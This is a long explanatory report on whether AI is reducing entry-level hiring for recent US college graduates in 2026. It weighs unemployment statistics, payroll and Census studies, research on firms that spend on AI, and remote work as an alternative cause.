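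Before the pandemic, graduate unemployment was last high after the financial crisis of 2008. In mid-2010 about 7 percent of recent graduates were unemployed, a higher rate than in 2026 but well below the nearly 10 percent for all workers. Olson explains that recessions first hit construction and manufacturing, which employ many people without degrees. In 2026 there was no recession, and overall unemployment was low. "But it's clearly feeling like a recession for young college graduates," the Harvard economist Larry Katz said in remarks that Entrepreneur republished.

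The gap has narrowed since graduation season. In *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, Gaines (2026) reported for NPR that 5.7 percent of recent graduates and 4.1 percent of all workers were unemployed in June, a gap of 1.6 points. In the third quarter the gap was about one point, judging by the headline of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment rate little changed at 4.2 percent in September 2026* (2026). This comparison is approximate because the official rate also counts workers over 65, whom the New York Fed leaves out.

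Young people without degrees still had a higher unemployment rate, at 7.2 percent in early 2026 by Olson's figures. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) found that unemployment had risen over three years for young people both with and without degrees. The institute took this as a sign that AI was probably not the main cause, since young graduates are much more likely to work in jobs exposed to AI.

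But graduates' unemployment had risen faster, so they seemed to be losing ground to people who skipped college. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and Young-adult Jobs* warns against relying on the unemployment rate for this comparison, because it leaves out people who stop looking for work. If 72 of 1,000 young people without degrees are unemployed and 20 of them stop looking, the unemployment rate falls from 7.2 percent to 5.3 percent, though nobody has found a job. Something like this seems to have happened, though more slowly. Between 2006 and 2025, the share of young people without degrees who were working or looking for work fell by 2.6 percentage points, compared with only 0.8 points among young graduates, according to Waldron's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*. So graduates seemed to lose ground partly because other young people left the labor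 force.

Brad Hershbein, an economist who studies employment, also criticizes the comparison with all workers. In the Upjohn Institute's *How is the job market for new college grads?* (2026), he acknowledges that recent graduates' unemployment rate is higher than the overall rate but calls the attention to this fact "misleading."

The figures also don't support some commentators' claim after the booing that a degree has lost its value. For now, the trouble is concentrated among people starting their careers. In April 2026 only 2.8 percent of workers aged 25 and over with at least a bachelor's degree were unemployed. Olson also cites a New York Fed estimate that the lifetime return on a degree is still about 12.5 percent. That estimate relies on what earlier graduates earned, so it would not yet reflect a lasting change that began with the class of 2026.

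### What people predicted, and what happened that summer

At a conference in April, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, called the situation a "hair-on-fire moment" and predicted that unemployment among recent graduates would reach 30 percent within two years, Semafor (2026) reported. The rate was 5.2 percent in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about 7 percent in mid-2010. Warner's forecast could still come true by the spring of 2028, but the rate would have to rise nearly sixfold, and so far it has fallen.

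Larry Fink, who runs BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, worried that the class of 2026 could face "the highest unemployment rate among them in years—even without a recession." Executives at AI companies disagreed. Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned in 2025 that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs, while Sam Altman of OpenAI has said he expected AI to have displaced more workers by now.

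The hiring outlook for the class of 2026 had improved by the time Schmidt and Caulfield gave their speeches. In a fall survey by the National Association of Colleges and Employers, employers planned to hire 2.4 percent fewer graduates from this class than from the one before. By the spring they planned to hire 5.6 percent more, according to *The Capability Transfer*. Employers can change their plans, though, and a survey of companies that recruit on campuses leaves out many others.

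The best early test of these worries is *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (2026), by Robert Fairlie and Jane Wu, economists at the University of California, Los Angeles. They used individual records from the Current Population Survey for June, July and August 2026 to study people aged 22 to 25 whose highest degree was a bachelor's and who were no longer enrolled in school. This group is younger than the New York Fed's and has a larger share of people looking for their first job after college.

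Young graduates' unemployment rises every summer, when a new class starts looking for work. In earlier years, it was nearly two percentage points higher in those three months than in the rest of the year. Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the previous four summers, since a comparison with the spring would have included this seasonal rise.

Unemployment among recent graduates was not unusual in the summer of 2026, according to TechSpot's *The AI job apocalypse hasn't hit recent college grads* (2026). The rate averaged 7.3 percent, higher than the 6.3 percent of 2022 but lower than the 7.8 percent of 2024. It rose in June and then started to fall, as it usually does. These rates are well above the New York Fed's mainly because they cover younger graduates during the worst months of the year.

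A steady rate could still hide an effect of AI if the economy was otherwise improving. To check for this, Fairlie and Wu compared recent graduates with college graduates aged 30 to 49 and with people their own age who had no degree. Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in a comparison group's unemployment rate from the change in the recent graduates' rate. If the recent graduates' rate had risen by two percentage points and the older graduates' by half a point, for example, the estimated effect would be one and a half points. Older graduates have similar education but more experience, while young people without degrees are similarly inexperienced but tend to do different work. Harm specific to new graduates should appear in both comparisons. Fairlie and Wu found no statistically significant increase in recent graduates' unemployment relative to either group.

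Fairlie and Wu also counted the "sidelined unemployed," their term for graduates who want a job but haven't looked for one in the past four weeks, perhaps because they are moving to another city. The official rate generally leaves these graduates out. Including them adds nearly two percentage points to recent graduates' unemployment rate, which would put it at around 9 percent for the summer. This broader rate did not rise significantly in 2026 either, so leaving these graduates out of the official rate did not conceal a sudden increase in their number.

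Fairlie and Wu examined whether unemployment in 2026 was related to an occupation's exposure to AI or to how easily people can do the job remotely. They found some evidence of a link with remote work.

The study could understate AI's effect on recent graduates in two ways. ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so if AI has gradually been making it harder to get a first job, most of the earlier summers used for comparison already include part of that effect. Fairlie and Wu had reason not to go further back, because the pandemic had distorted the labor market in the years before. Also, if AI is hurting older graduates, or young people without degrees, as much as recent graduates, comparing recent graduates with that group won't show the harm.

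The survey is also too small to detect a modest effect on such a narrow group. If it reached, say, 2,000 of these graduates in the labor force each summer, the margin of error would be about 1.1 percentage points either way for a rate of 7.3 percent, and about 1.6 points for the difference between two summers. A true increase of one point, or ten more unemployed graduates per 1,000, could then easily have gone undetected. The increase may have been larger for the class of 2026, because the group also includes three earlier classes. If the new class was a quarter of the sample, its rate could have risen by four points while the group's rose by only one.

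Even so, a survey of this size would have shown any large move toward Warner's 30 percent. Fink's worry did not come true that summer either, since the estimated rate had been higher two years earlier. AI could still have had a small effect on unemployment and a larger one on the types of jobs that graduates get. TechSpot points out that companies exposed to AI could hire fewer beginners without raising unemployment if those beginners find work elsewhere. The rise in underemployment is consistent with that, but it doesn't show that AI was the cause.

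### Which graduates had the most trouble

Prospects varied considerably by field. Laura Ullrich, an economist at the job site Indeed, told Semafor that graduates in computer science, business and data analytics were struggling most, while jobs were still available for nurses, therapists and civil engineers. For years, students who wanted a secure career were usually told to study computer science. Its recent graduates now have some of the highest unemployment rates of any major, Olson writes. He adds that the number of computer science degrees had more than doubled while openings shrank, so these graduates would have faced more competition even if AI had not improved.

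The New York Fed publishes precise rates by major once a year, based on a separate annual survey, so they are less current than the national rates. The figures available at graduation described earlier classes.

The Economic Policy Institute found that 85 percent of young graduates with jobs worked in occupations where employment had grown strongly in recent years. This is reassuring about the economy as a whole, but less so for graduates looking for work, because an occupation can grow by hiring experienced people. The figure also excludes graduates without jobs.

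Ullrich singled out technical and commercial fields, whereas Caulfield was speaking to arts and communication graduates. Writers and artists may also have struggled to find work, but judging by job prospects alone, one would have expected the loudest boos from computer science graduates.

### Sending out hundreds of applications

Some applicants' experiences sound much worse than one would expect from an unemployment rate of 5 or 6 percent. Irene Chang graduated from Georgia Tech in May with a degree in industrial and systems engineering, which she chose partly because she thought it would lead to a stable career. By August she had sent about 450 applications, mostly for entry-level data analyst jobs, and had about 19 interviews but no offers. Jacqueline Kline, who had completed several internships and just finished a master's degree in communications at Florida State University, had applied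 for more than 500 entry-level jobs since December. "It's hard knowing that I'm doing everything that I can," she told Gaines.

Some of the offers graduates received were for unpaid or temporary work. Vaishali Hireraddi, a master's student in business analytics at the University of California, Davis, had applied for 500 jobs by May and received two offers, both unpaid. One company said it would pay her eventually, when it had enough money. Ezra Rosser, who graduated in fine arts from the Savannah College of Art and Design in December, got an internship after about 100 applications, but it was due to end in July, and the employer would not promise anything after that.

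The official figures would miss several of these people. Chang was 21 when NPR interviewed her, too young for either the New York Fed's group or Fairlie and Wu's. Hireraddi fell outside both groups because she was still enrolled when she spoke to Semafor. Rosser counted as employed during his paid internship. Kline, at 25, belonged in the New York Fed's data, but her master's degree excluded her from Fairlie and Wu's. The same rules applied in earlier years, so they don't undermine the trends, but they help explain why the statistics can make the job market look better than it feels to a graduating class.

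The number of applications is a poor measure of how scarce jobs are, because applying has become so easy. Hireraddi pastes her résumé and a job description into Anthropic's AI model Claude, which rewrites the résumé with the right keywords for the employer's screening software. If many people do this, everyone has to apply for more jobs to get the same result. If 1,000 graduates compete for 100 jobs and each sends 50 applications, employers make one hire for every 500 applications. If each graduate sends 100 instead, employers make one hire for every 1,000, but the same number of graduates get jobs. Semafor reported that postings on the networking site LinkedIn were attracting twice as many applications as in 2022. More unemployed people could explain part of the increase, but easier applications probably explain a lot of it.

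The search is still discouraging for applicants, who get hundreds of rejections or no reply at all. The number of applications may also make the market seem worse to graduates than it is, since older relatives and friends who sent out 30 would reasonably find 450 shocking. Reporters writing about a hard job market tend to look for people who are struggling, so Chang and Kline are probably not typical of their classes.

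Chang and Kline both thought AI might be part of the reason they had trouble finding work. In a ZipRecruiter survey that Gaines cites, 47 percent of recent graduates said AI had already affected hiring in their field. Applicants know when a search is hard, but they rarely learn why an employer didn't hire them or whether it filled the job.

### The lasting cost of a bad start

A weak job market can hurt graduates long after it recovers. Lisa Kahn, an economist at the University of Rochester, compared people who left college around the deep recession of the early 1980s with similar people who graduated in better times. Those who started in the weak market took lower-paying jobs than they probably would have otherwise. Fifteen years after graduation, they were still earning less, on average, than the others.

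The gap lasts because raises build on a lower starting salary. If one graduate starts at $50,000 and another at $55,000, and both get raises of 3 percent a year, after 15 years they earn about $78,000 and $86,000, and the difference has grown from $5,000 to nearly $8,000. In practice, some people catch up by changing employers, while others fall further behind because their first job taught them less.

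Kahn expects something similar for the current graduates. "There are going to be lasting effects," she told The New York Times. She thought people who finished college a little earlier or later would probably do better. The New York Fed economists who studied remote work and youth unemployment also warned that being out of work early in a career can do lasting harm, according to FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*.

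It is unclear how far Kahn's results apply to 2026. The graduates in her study entered a labor market that was bad for nearly everyone, while the class of 2026 graduated with overall unemployment at around 4 percent. That should make it easier to move to a better job after a poor start, which would shrink the penalty. But if employers are specifically reluctant to hire beginners, a low overall rate does little to help graduates without experience. The harm in the 1980s came largely from graduates settling for worse jobs, which may be happening again, since underemployment was rising in 2026. A graduate who takes a job outside their field to pay the rent is no longer counted as unemployed, but may still be earning less because of it well into the 2030s.

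## Is AI reducing entry-level hiring?

Employment of people in their early twenties has fallen in the occupations most exposed to AI, mainly because employers are hiring fewer of them. Researchers still disagree about how much of the fall AI has caused. Several studies that compare occupations or industries find a decline among beginners, while a large study of companies that pay for AI found that those spending the most on it hired more beginners.

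### Why AI might replace beginners first

Irene Chang, the engineering graduate with about 450 applications, told Gaines that entry-level skills are "something that AI can do very efficiently." The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson makes this argument in more detail. AI language models learn from text, so they are good at applying *codified knowledge*, which is written down in documents such as textbooks and manuals. New graduates depend on this knowledge too, because they don't have much else to offer yet. Experienced workers also have *tacit knowledge*, which comes from practice and is hard to write down, such as a sense of which customer complaints are serious. Brynjolfsson therefore thinks they compete less with AI.

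Davis, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, explains in *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest* why AI could hurt beginners and help their bosses. For example, a junior credit analyst's most skilled task might be calculating ratios from a company's accounts, as taught in college. For a senior analyst, those ratios are routine, and the skilled work is judging whether to believe the company's managers. If AI calculates the ratios, the senior analyst gets more time for judgment, but the junior analyst loses the task that justified a salary.

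Fairlie and Wu point out that companies may respond to a new technology by cutting hiring before they lay off existing staff. A modest fall in employment can therefore mean a much larger fall in a new graduate's chances of being hired. Suppose a bank has 100 junior analysts and normally hires 25 a year to replace those who quit or are promoted. If it hires only 15 one year, it will have 90 junior analysts at the end of that year without laying anyone off, but graduates will have had 40 percent fewer openings.

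AI could also increase entry-level hiring. If it lets beginners do work that used to require years of experience, employers may want more of them. Cheaper work can also attract more customers. If AI halves the time a bank's analysts need for a report and clients order three times as many reports, the bank needs more analysts. The argument about written knowledge gives a reason to expect AI to hurt beginners' job prospects, but only employment data can show whether it has.

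Davis also doubts that companies can go without beginners forever, because all experienced workers start as beginners. But a company that pays to train people can lose them to a competitor, so each company may prefer to let others do the training, even if all of them end up short of experienced staff.

### The payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), a paper first released in August 2025. It uses records from ADP, which handles payroll for employers of more than 26 million US workers. The main sample follows the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026 and includes between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers. The paper sorts occupations into five groups by AI exposure. Its main exposure measure relies on ratings by the AI model GPT-4 of how much language models could speed up each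 of an occupation's tasks.

Their headline result is a relative decline in employment, which measures how far exposed occupations fell behind others rather than how many jobs were lost. Suppose exposed occupations used to employ 100 young people and now employ 90, while other occupations have grown from 100 to 107. The exposed occupations would employ 107 if they had kept pace, so the relative decline is about 16 percent, even though their employment fell by only 10 percent. The relative decline would also be about 16 percent if the exposed occupations had stayed at 100 and the others had grown to 119, with no jobs lost.

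In the actual data, exposed occupations did lose young workers:

| Workers in the payroll sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ages 22–25, two most exposed groups of occupations | −11% |
| Ages 22–25, three least exposed groups | +10% |
| Ages 22–25, all occupations | −2% |
| Ages 35–40, all occupations | +11% |
| All ages, most exposed group | +4% |
| All ages, all occupations | +6% |

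For workers aged 22 to 25, a fall from 100 to 89 against a rise from 100 to 110 is a relative decline of 19 percent, compared with 15 percent in July 2025. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers, and employment in the most exposed group as a whole still grew. These figures are evidence against the idea that AI is already eliminating jobs across the economy.

The difference between age groups also makes falling demand for software or customer service a less likely explanation, since employers would presumably have needed fewer experienced people too. But the difference doesn't rule out causes that affect beginners most, such as remote work.

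Brynjolfsson and colleagues then checked whether young workers were losing jobs or failing to get them. They counted a hire when someone joined a firm's payroll from one month to the next, and a separation when someone left it. A gap in hiring opened up between highly exposed occupations and those with little exposure, as we would expect from the argument about beginners. Separations among young workers have become less common since 2022, and they fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in those with little exposure. If employers had been dismissing beginners and giving their work to AI, separations should have risen.

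The type of AI use seems to matter as well. Anthropic's data on how people use its Claude model distinguishes between conversations in which Claude does a task for the user and those in which it helps the user do it. Young people's employment fell most in occupations where Claude tended to do the task. An increase of one standard deviation in this kind of use, roughly the typical difference between occupations, was associated with about 10 percent lower employment growth for workers aged 22 to 25, and the link weakened with age. Occupations where people mostly used Claude for help showed no similar decline, and workers over 40 did slightly better in them. This is stronger evidence for AI's involvement than exposure ratings alone, though it comes from the users of one company's product.

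A more direct test of the theory gave it less support. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had an OpenAI model score 7,514 job titles for their reliance on codified (textbook) knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, and employment of older workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. But the result for young workers was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for how many people in each occupation had college degrees. Jobs that rely on codified knowledge mostly require degrees, so it is hard to tell which of the two explains the slower growth.

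### Why the estimates range from 5 to 19 percent

Many news reports, including Gaines's in August, give the decline as 16 percent. That figure comes from an earlier version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which controlled for shocks to individual firms. Suppose a software company loses its biggest customer and hires fewer people for every kind of job. Most of its young employees work in occupations exposed to AI, so a simple comparison across the economy would make the drop in hiring look like an effect of AI. The control avoids this by comparing more and less exposed jobs at the same firm in the same month. If the company cuts both by the same proportion, the cuts don't affect the estimate.

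The 16 and 19 percent figures come from different methods, so the gap between them doesn't show how much the decline grew. The earlier figure comparable to the 19 percent is 15 percent.

Estimates that control for firms' troubles have also weakened. In August 2025, the estimated decline in the most exposed group of occupations was about 11 percent. Brynjolfsson and colleagues have since added newer data and improved how they match job titles to occupations. With the original rules for choosing firms, the estimate is now about 5 percent and not statistically significant, while the estimate for the second most exposed group is about 12 percent and still significant. With looser rules, both are significant, at about 7 and 11 percent. Part of the 19 percent gap could therefore come from weak hiring at firms that employ many young people in exposed jobs.

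The estimated effect also depends heavily on whether it is adjusted for education. In a sample of firms that goes back to 2018, young workers' employment grew 18 percentage points less in the occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed. Adjusting for the share of college graduates in each occupation halves this gap to nine points. It is unclear which figure is better. The adjustment removes part of AI's effect if employers need fewer graduates because AI can do what graduates learned in college, but it correctly removes something unrelated to AI if the pandemic left recent graduates less well prepared. Education can't be the whole explanation, because young workers also lost ground in exposed occupations that rarely require a degree.

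The payroll sample also differs from the country in having few very small firms and too many jobs with high AI exposure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared it with the American Community Survey, a large annual government survey. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was about 13 points in the payroll sample but only two in the survey, too small to distinguish from zero.

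In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps, 23 points in the payroll sample and 21 in the survey. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young workers' employment growing about 25 points faster in the most exposed occupations. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey explain part of the difference, but some graduates who would once have gone to a bank or a software company may also have found office jobs at a hospital or a school district. The 19 percent figure is therefore probably too high for young Americans in general, though it may be about right for those who want to work in finance or technology.

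Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) describe their results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates of the effect of AI" in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a summary of the new version. Brynjolfsson went a little further when he told Gaines that AI is "part of the story and the evidence is building."

### Evidence from government records and surveys

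*You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, avoids the payroll study's main weakness, its dependence on one company's customers, by using government records that link workers to their employers. It compares industries within each state. In the 20 percent of these industries most exposed to AI, employment of people aged 22 to 24 fell by 12 percent over the ten quarters after ChatGPT came out, adjusted for other factors. It remained stable in less exposed industries. As in the payroll study, the fall was mainly due to reduced hiring.

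Tucker found that the rate of hiring had largely recovered by early 2025, but the same rate means fewer hires when firms employ fewer young workers. A firm with 100 young workers that hires 20 a year has a hiring rate of 20 percent. If it shrinks to 85 young workers and hires 17, the rate is 20 percent again, but three fewer people get jobs there each year.

These records are also limited because they classify people by industry, so a hospital's billing clerks and nurses get the same exposure score. The drop in hiring came almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. That timing is consistent with AI being a cause, but few companies could have reorganized their work around a new chatbot within a few months. Some may have held back on hiring because they expected AI to improve, but such a quick drop also suggests that other causes were involved.

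Atkinson and Yamco of the Dallas Fed found a smaller decline in Current Population Survey data in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*. They divided occupations into three groups by AI exposure. The share of people aged 20 to 24 working in the most exposed group fell from 16.4 percent in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025, a relative drop of about 5 percent.

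This is too small to affect national unemployment much. People aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, so even if everyone missing from these jobs had become unemployed, the national rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points. The losses could still matter a great deal to graduates who trained for those occupations.

Atkinson and Yamco also found no increase in young people moving from exposed jobs into unemployment, and unemployed young people with a background in exposed work were finding jobs at about the same rate as others. But from late 2023, among young people entering from outside the labor force, including students leaving college, the share who immediately found a job in the most exposed occupations fell by more than three percentage points.

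The survey records an unemployed person's most recent occupation, not the one they are trying to enter. A computer science graduate who used to wait tables and can't find a programming job counts as an unemployed waiter. This makes it hard to detect AI's effect on new graduates by comparing unemployment between occupations, and probably weakens Fairlie and Wu's use of that comparison in their study of the summer of 2026.

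Payroll records, government employment records and a household survey all point to less hiring of young people in jobs exposed to AI. Their agreement is good evidence that the decline is real, but weaker evidence that AI caused it, partly because Atkinson and Yamco used the same exposure ratings as Brynjolfsson and colleagues. If the occupations rated as highly exposed share some other problem, its effects would look like AI's in both studies.

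### Wages and unemployment claims

Davis found that wages were not falling in occupations exposed to AI, though they should fall along with employment if AI were simply replacing workers. Employment in computer systems design dropped by 5 percent after the fall of 2022, but average weekly pay rose by 16.7 percent, compared with 7.5 percent nationally. Davis takes this as a sign that AI replaces some workers and helps others.

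Davis calculated how much more experienced workers earn than beginners in 205 occupations and found a median premium of 40 percent. In occupations with no premium, wage growth was 0.28 percentage points slower for each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. In those with some of the highest premiums, it was about 0.2 points faster. These results are consistent with AI competing with beginners and assisting experienced workers, though the differences are small.

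Average pay may have risen partly because firms employ fewer beginners. Suppose a firm has ten beginners earning $60,000 and ten experienced workers earning $120,000, for an average of $90,000. If it hires fewer beginners and ends up with five, the average rises to $100,000 without anyone getting a raise. This effect is strongest where beginners earn much less than their colleagues, as in Davis's high-premium occupations. Rising average pay is therefore consistent with a shortage of jobs for beginners, but it isn't good evidence that AI has made experienced workers more valuable. In the payroll study, which followed individual workers' base salaries, pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs.

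Unemployment insurance claims measure layoffs, so they are a poor test of whether employers have stopped hiring beginners. In *Tracking AI-Related Job Loss Using Unemployment Insurance Claims Data in California*, Hyman, von Wachter and colleagues (2026) found no statewide increase in claims from workers in AI-exposed occupations up to May 2026. But monthly claims from bachelor's degree holders in highly exposed jobs rose from roughly 13,000 in November 2022 to more than 22,000 in July 2023, then fell to about 16,000 by May 2026. The peak came when technology companies were reversing their pandemic hiring, so much of the increase may have had little to do with AI.

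Hyman and colleagues found no disproportionate increase in unemployment insurance claims among young people. This doesn't contradict the payroll study, because graduates who have never had a job can't file them. Many young workers also haven't worked long enough to qualify, or don't know they're eligible.

### Studies that find little effect

Some of the evidence against an effect of AI comes from job postings. In *Do Job Postings Show Early Labor Market Effects of AI?* (2026), Audoly, Guerin and Topa of the New York Fed used a large database of online postings to see whether openings in AI-exposed occupations had fallen unusually far since ChatGPT's release. They found that hiring had slowed overall but saw little sign of a separate decline due to AI. In July 2026, the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research reported that postings for software developers, a highly exposed occupation,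 had grown faster over the past year than postings for other jobs.

But Conversable Economist describes charts in the same SIEPR brief showing that the numbers of software developers and customer service workers under 30 fell after ChatGPT came out, while the numbers of older workers held steady or rose. Both findings can be correct if employers are advertising for developers but choosing experienced ones. Advertisements also don't always lead to hires, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that AI leads employers to post more jobs that they are less serious about filling.

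Fairlie and Wu list several other 2026 papers on each side. They place one by Westby, Modestino and Cheng among the studies that find sizable declines, and papers by Liu and Webber and by Hartley and colleagues among those that find limited effects or favor other explanations. They suggest that the findings differ partly because most of the data come from the early years of AI's spread through workplaces.

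### Growth at the heaviest spenders

The strongest evidence against the idea that AI replaces entry-level workers comes from companies that pay for AI. The University of Chicago economist Anders Humlum told Gaines that if AI were replacing these workers, its heaviest users should be hiring fewer people, yet "they are hiring more than anyone else." He was referring to *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026). The study matched spending records from Ramp, which processes companies' card and bill payments, with employment histories that the data company Revelio Labs compiles from public online profiles.

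Their data cover 21,559 US firms from January 2021 to February 2026. A firm counted as an adopter once it had spent at least $100 on AI in each of three consecutive months. The third of adopters with the highest AI spending per employee were the heavy spenders, and the rest were light spenders. The staff numbers in this table are from just before adoption or, for firms that never adopted, from December 2024:

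| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average staff | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Average entry-level staff | 66 | 100 | 10 |
| Median growth in staff over the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
| Monthly AI spending per employee | None or very little | $2.78 | $33.67 |
| Effect on entry-level staff over the next two years | Not applicable | No significant change | +12% |

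Total staff at firms that spent heavily on AI grew by about 10 percent relative to similar firms that had not yet adopted it. Entry-level staff grew by 12 percent, so their share of the workforce rose slightly. Staff also grew in engineering and customer service, two of the areas where people most expect AI to replace workers.

The heavy spenders are very small, however, so a 12 percent increase from ten entry-level workers is about one extra person per firm. Before adoption, the light spenders employed about 770,000 people and the heavy spenders about 44,000, so a typical graduate is far more likely to end up at a light spender. Entry-level employment at the light spenders fell by an estimated 1.7 percent, with a margin of error from a fall of about 5 percent to a gain of about 2 percent. Entry-level workers' share of all staff there also fell by half a percentage point, which was statistically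 significant. The study's results are therefore consistent with a modest decline in entry-level hiring at the light spenders, which have most of the jobs at adopting firms.

The study's definition of entry-level is also broad. It is based on job seniority, not age, and covers about half of the staff at firms that never adopted AI. Many of these people have presumably been working for years, so a company could add workers in this category without hiring anyone straight out of college.

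### Do growing companies simply buy more AI?

The table shows that heavy spenders were growing quickly before they adopted AI. About a third of all adopters had venture capital backing, compared with fewer than one in ten other firms. Expanding companies have more money for both software and staff, so comparing adopters with firms that never adopted AI would exaggerate AI's effect.

To account for this, Kharazian and colleagues compared each group of adopters with similar firms that adopted AI later. These firms had also been growing, and before adoption the two groups' staff numbers mostly moved together. The match was worse for heavy spenders than for light ones. In two of the 11 months examined before adoption, entry-level staff numbers at the heavy spenders already differed significantly from those at the comparison firms.

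Even if companies matched perfectly before adopting AI, differences in when they raised money could distort the comparison. Suppose two startups have grown at the same rate. One raises $5 million this spring, buys AI tools and hires ten people. The other does the same a year later. During that year, only the first has the AI tools and the extra staff. The study would attribute the difference in hiring to AI, even if the money explains all of it.

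The gains grew from almost nothing in the month of adoption to about 7 percent after six months and 21 percent after a year. Kharazian and colleagues suggest that this took time because companies have to learn how to use AI well. That is reasonable, but new funding could also produce a gradual rise, since companies need months to find and hire people. When the researchers analyzed each sector separately, the gains were statistically significant only in the information sector, which includes software and internet companies. The study is better evidence that companies can spend heavily on AI and still hire beginners than that the spending causes the hiring.

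Both companies behind the study also have a commercial interest in the subject. All three researchers work for Ramp or Revelio Labs. A finding that AI helps companies grow is good publicity for Ramp, which HCAMag's *Companies spending most on AI are hiring faster than everyone else* describes as an "AI finance platform for businesses." Revelio sells the kind of workforce data used in the study. Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI, which goes well beyond their evidence. But they published the mismatch before adoption and the weak results outside the information sector, so readers can judge the study without relying on their conclusions. The payroll study also has business ties, since ADP provided the data and supports the Stanford lab that produced it.

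A 2025 study by Humlum and Vestergaard, cited by Hyman and colleagues, found that Danish firms did not significantly change their employment patterns when they adopted AI. Denmark's labor market differs from the American one, but the result is a reason to doubt that AI quickly causes large cuts or rapid growth at the firms that use it.

### How beginners' jobs can decline while AI adopters grow

The payroll study and the Ramp study can both be right. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 beginners, 50 of them at companies that spend heavily on AI. If those companies increase their number of beginners by 12 percent, to 56, and the other companies cut theirs by 10 percent, from 950 to 855, the total falls about 9 percent, to 911, even though the heaviest AI users are hiring.

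AI could be responsible for both changes. Suppose a small advertising firm uses AI to write copy more cheaply, wins clients from an older agency and hires two beginners. The agency, which hardly uses AI, now has less work and leaves ten entry-level jobs unfilled. AI has eliminated eight entry-level jobs overall, even though the firm that adopted it grew. Humlum's argument doesn't account for this possibility because it covers only harm at the companies that buy AI. Employers that have barely started using AI might also put off hiring because they expect to need fewer people soon.

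Comparing whole states avoids part of this problem, because a state includes both the companies that gain customers and many of those that lose them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment in the most exposed occupations fell by about 19 percent in the states where people use Claude most, and fell least in the states where they use it least. This is consistent with AI reducing entry-level employment overall. But Claude use is probably heaviest in states with many technology companies, and those states may have lost entry-level jobs for other reasons.

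The payroll sample could also exaggerate the decline by missing jobs at new companies. Its main version includes only firms that have existed since at least January 2021, and few of them employ under ten people. If beginners are moving from large employers to startups, the sample would capture the drop in hiring at large employers but miss the new jobs at startups. A better test would combine payroll records with data on AI spending for firms of all sizes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not do this with ADP's data because the firms in it are anonymous.

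## Could remote work or a general hiring slowdown be the cause?

Remote work and the hiring slowdown have probably both made it harder for graduates to find a first job. For the years up to about 2024, the evidence that remote work hurt them is at least as good as the evidence that AI did. Employers in most industries have also been hiring unusually few people of any age. But neither cause easily explains why things kept getting worse for young workers in AI-exposed jobs until mid-2026.

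### Why employers might avoid beginners for remote jobs

At first, a new graduate often costs an employer more than they produce, because experienced colleagues have to spend time teaching them. The Harvard economist David Deming compares hiring beginners to a capital investment, which a company pays for now and profits from years later. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, he argues that working from home made this investment less attractive, since beginners learn more slowly from colleagues they rarely see in person.

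Remote work also lets companies recruit experienced people from much farther away. In 2019, fewer than 4 percent of workers lived more than 50 miles from their workplace. Among new hires, the share is now above 12 percent. A graduate in Ohio who applies to a local firm may be competing with someone in Oregon who has five years of experience.

Remote work has outlasted the pandemic. Americans worked from home on about 5 percent of workdays in 2019, more than 60 percent during the pandemic, and 25 percent in May 2026.

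The best evidence that distance hurts beginners comes from software engineers at one large company. *Remote Work Leaves Younger Workers Sidelined* (Emanuel, Harrington and Pallais, 2026), a post on a New York Fed blog, reports that engineers who sat near their teammates received more feedback and mentoring, and that younger engineers lost the most when they were apart. Deming notes that being in another building on the same campus reduced feedback as much as being on a video call. Senior engineers wrote more code at home because they spent less time mentoring, so a company could easily see the gains from remote work before it noticed the harm to beginners.

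The company also hired fewer inexperienced people and more experienced ones while its offices were closed. When they reopened, it went back to hiring younger workers, except on teams whose members worked in different places. The company faced the same interest rates and could buy the same AI tools for both kinds of team, so distance is the more likely reason for the difference. However, this evidence comes from only one company, and its engineers review each other's code in writing, which few other professions do.

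Peter Cappelli, who studies management at the Wharton School, heard similar complaints in group interviews with about 760 employees of a multinational financial company. They said junior employees "were lost much longer" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *What if remote work—or the millennial boss—is the real Gen Z hiring*).

### Jobs exposed to both AI and remote work

Most jobs that people can do from home are also jobs that AI could help with. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, ranked 683 occupations by exposure to remote work and again by exposure to AI, and found a correlation of 0.77 (1 would mean identical rankings). Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both lists, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom.

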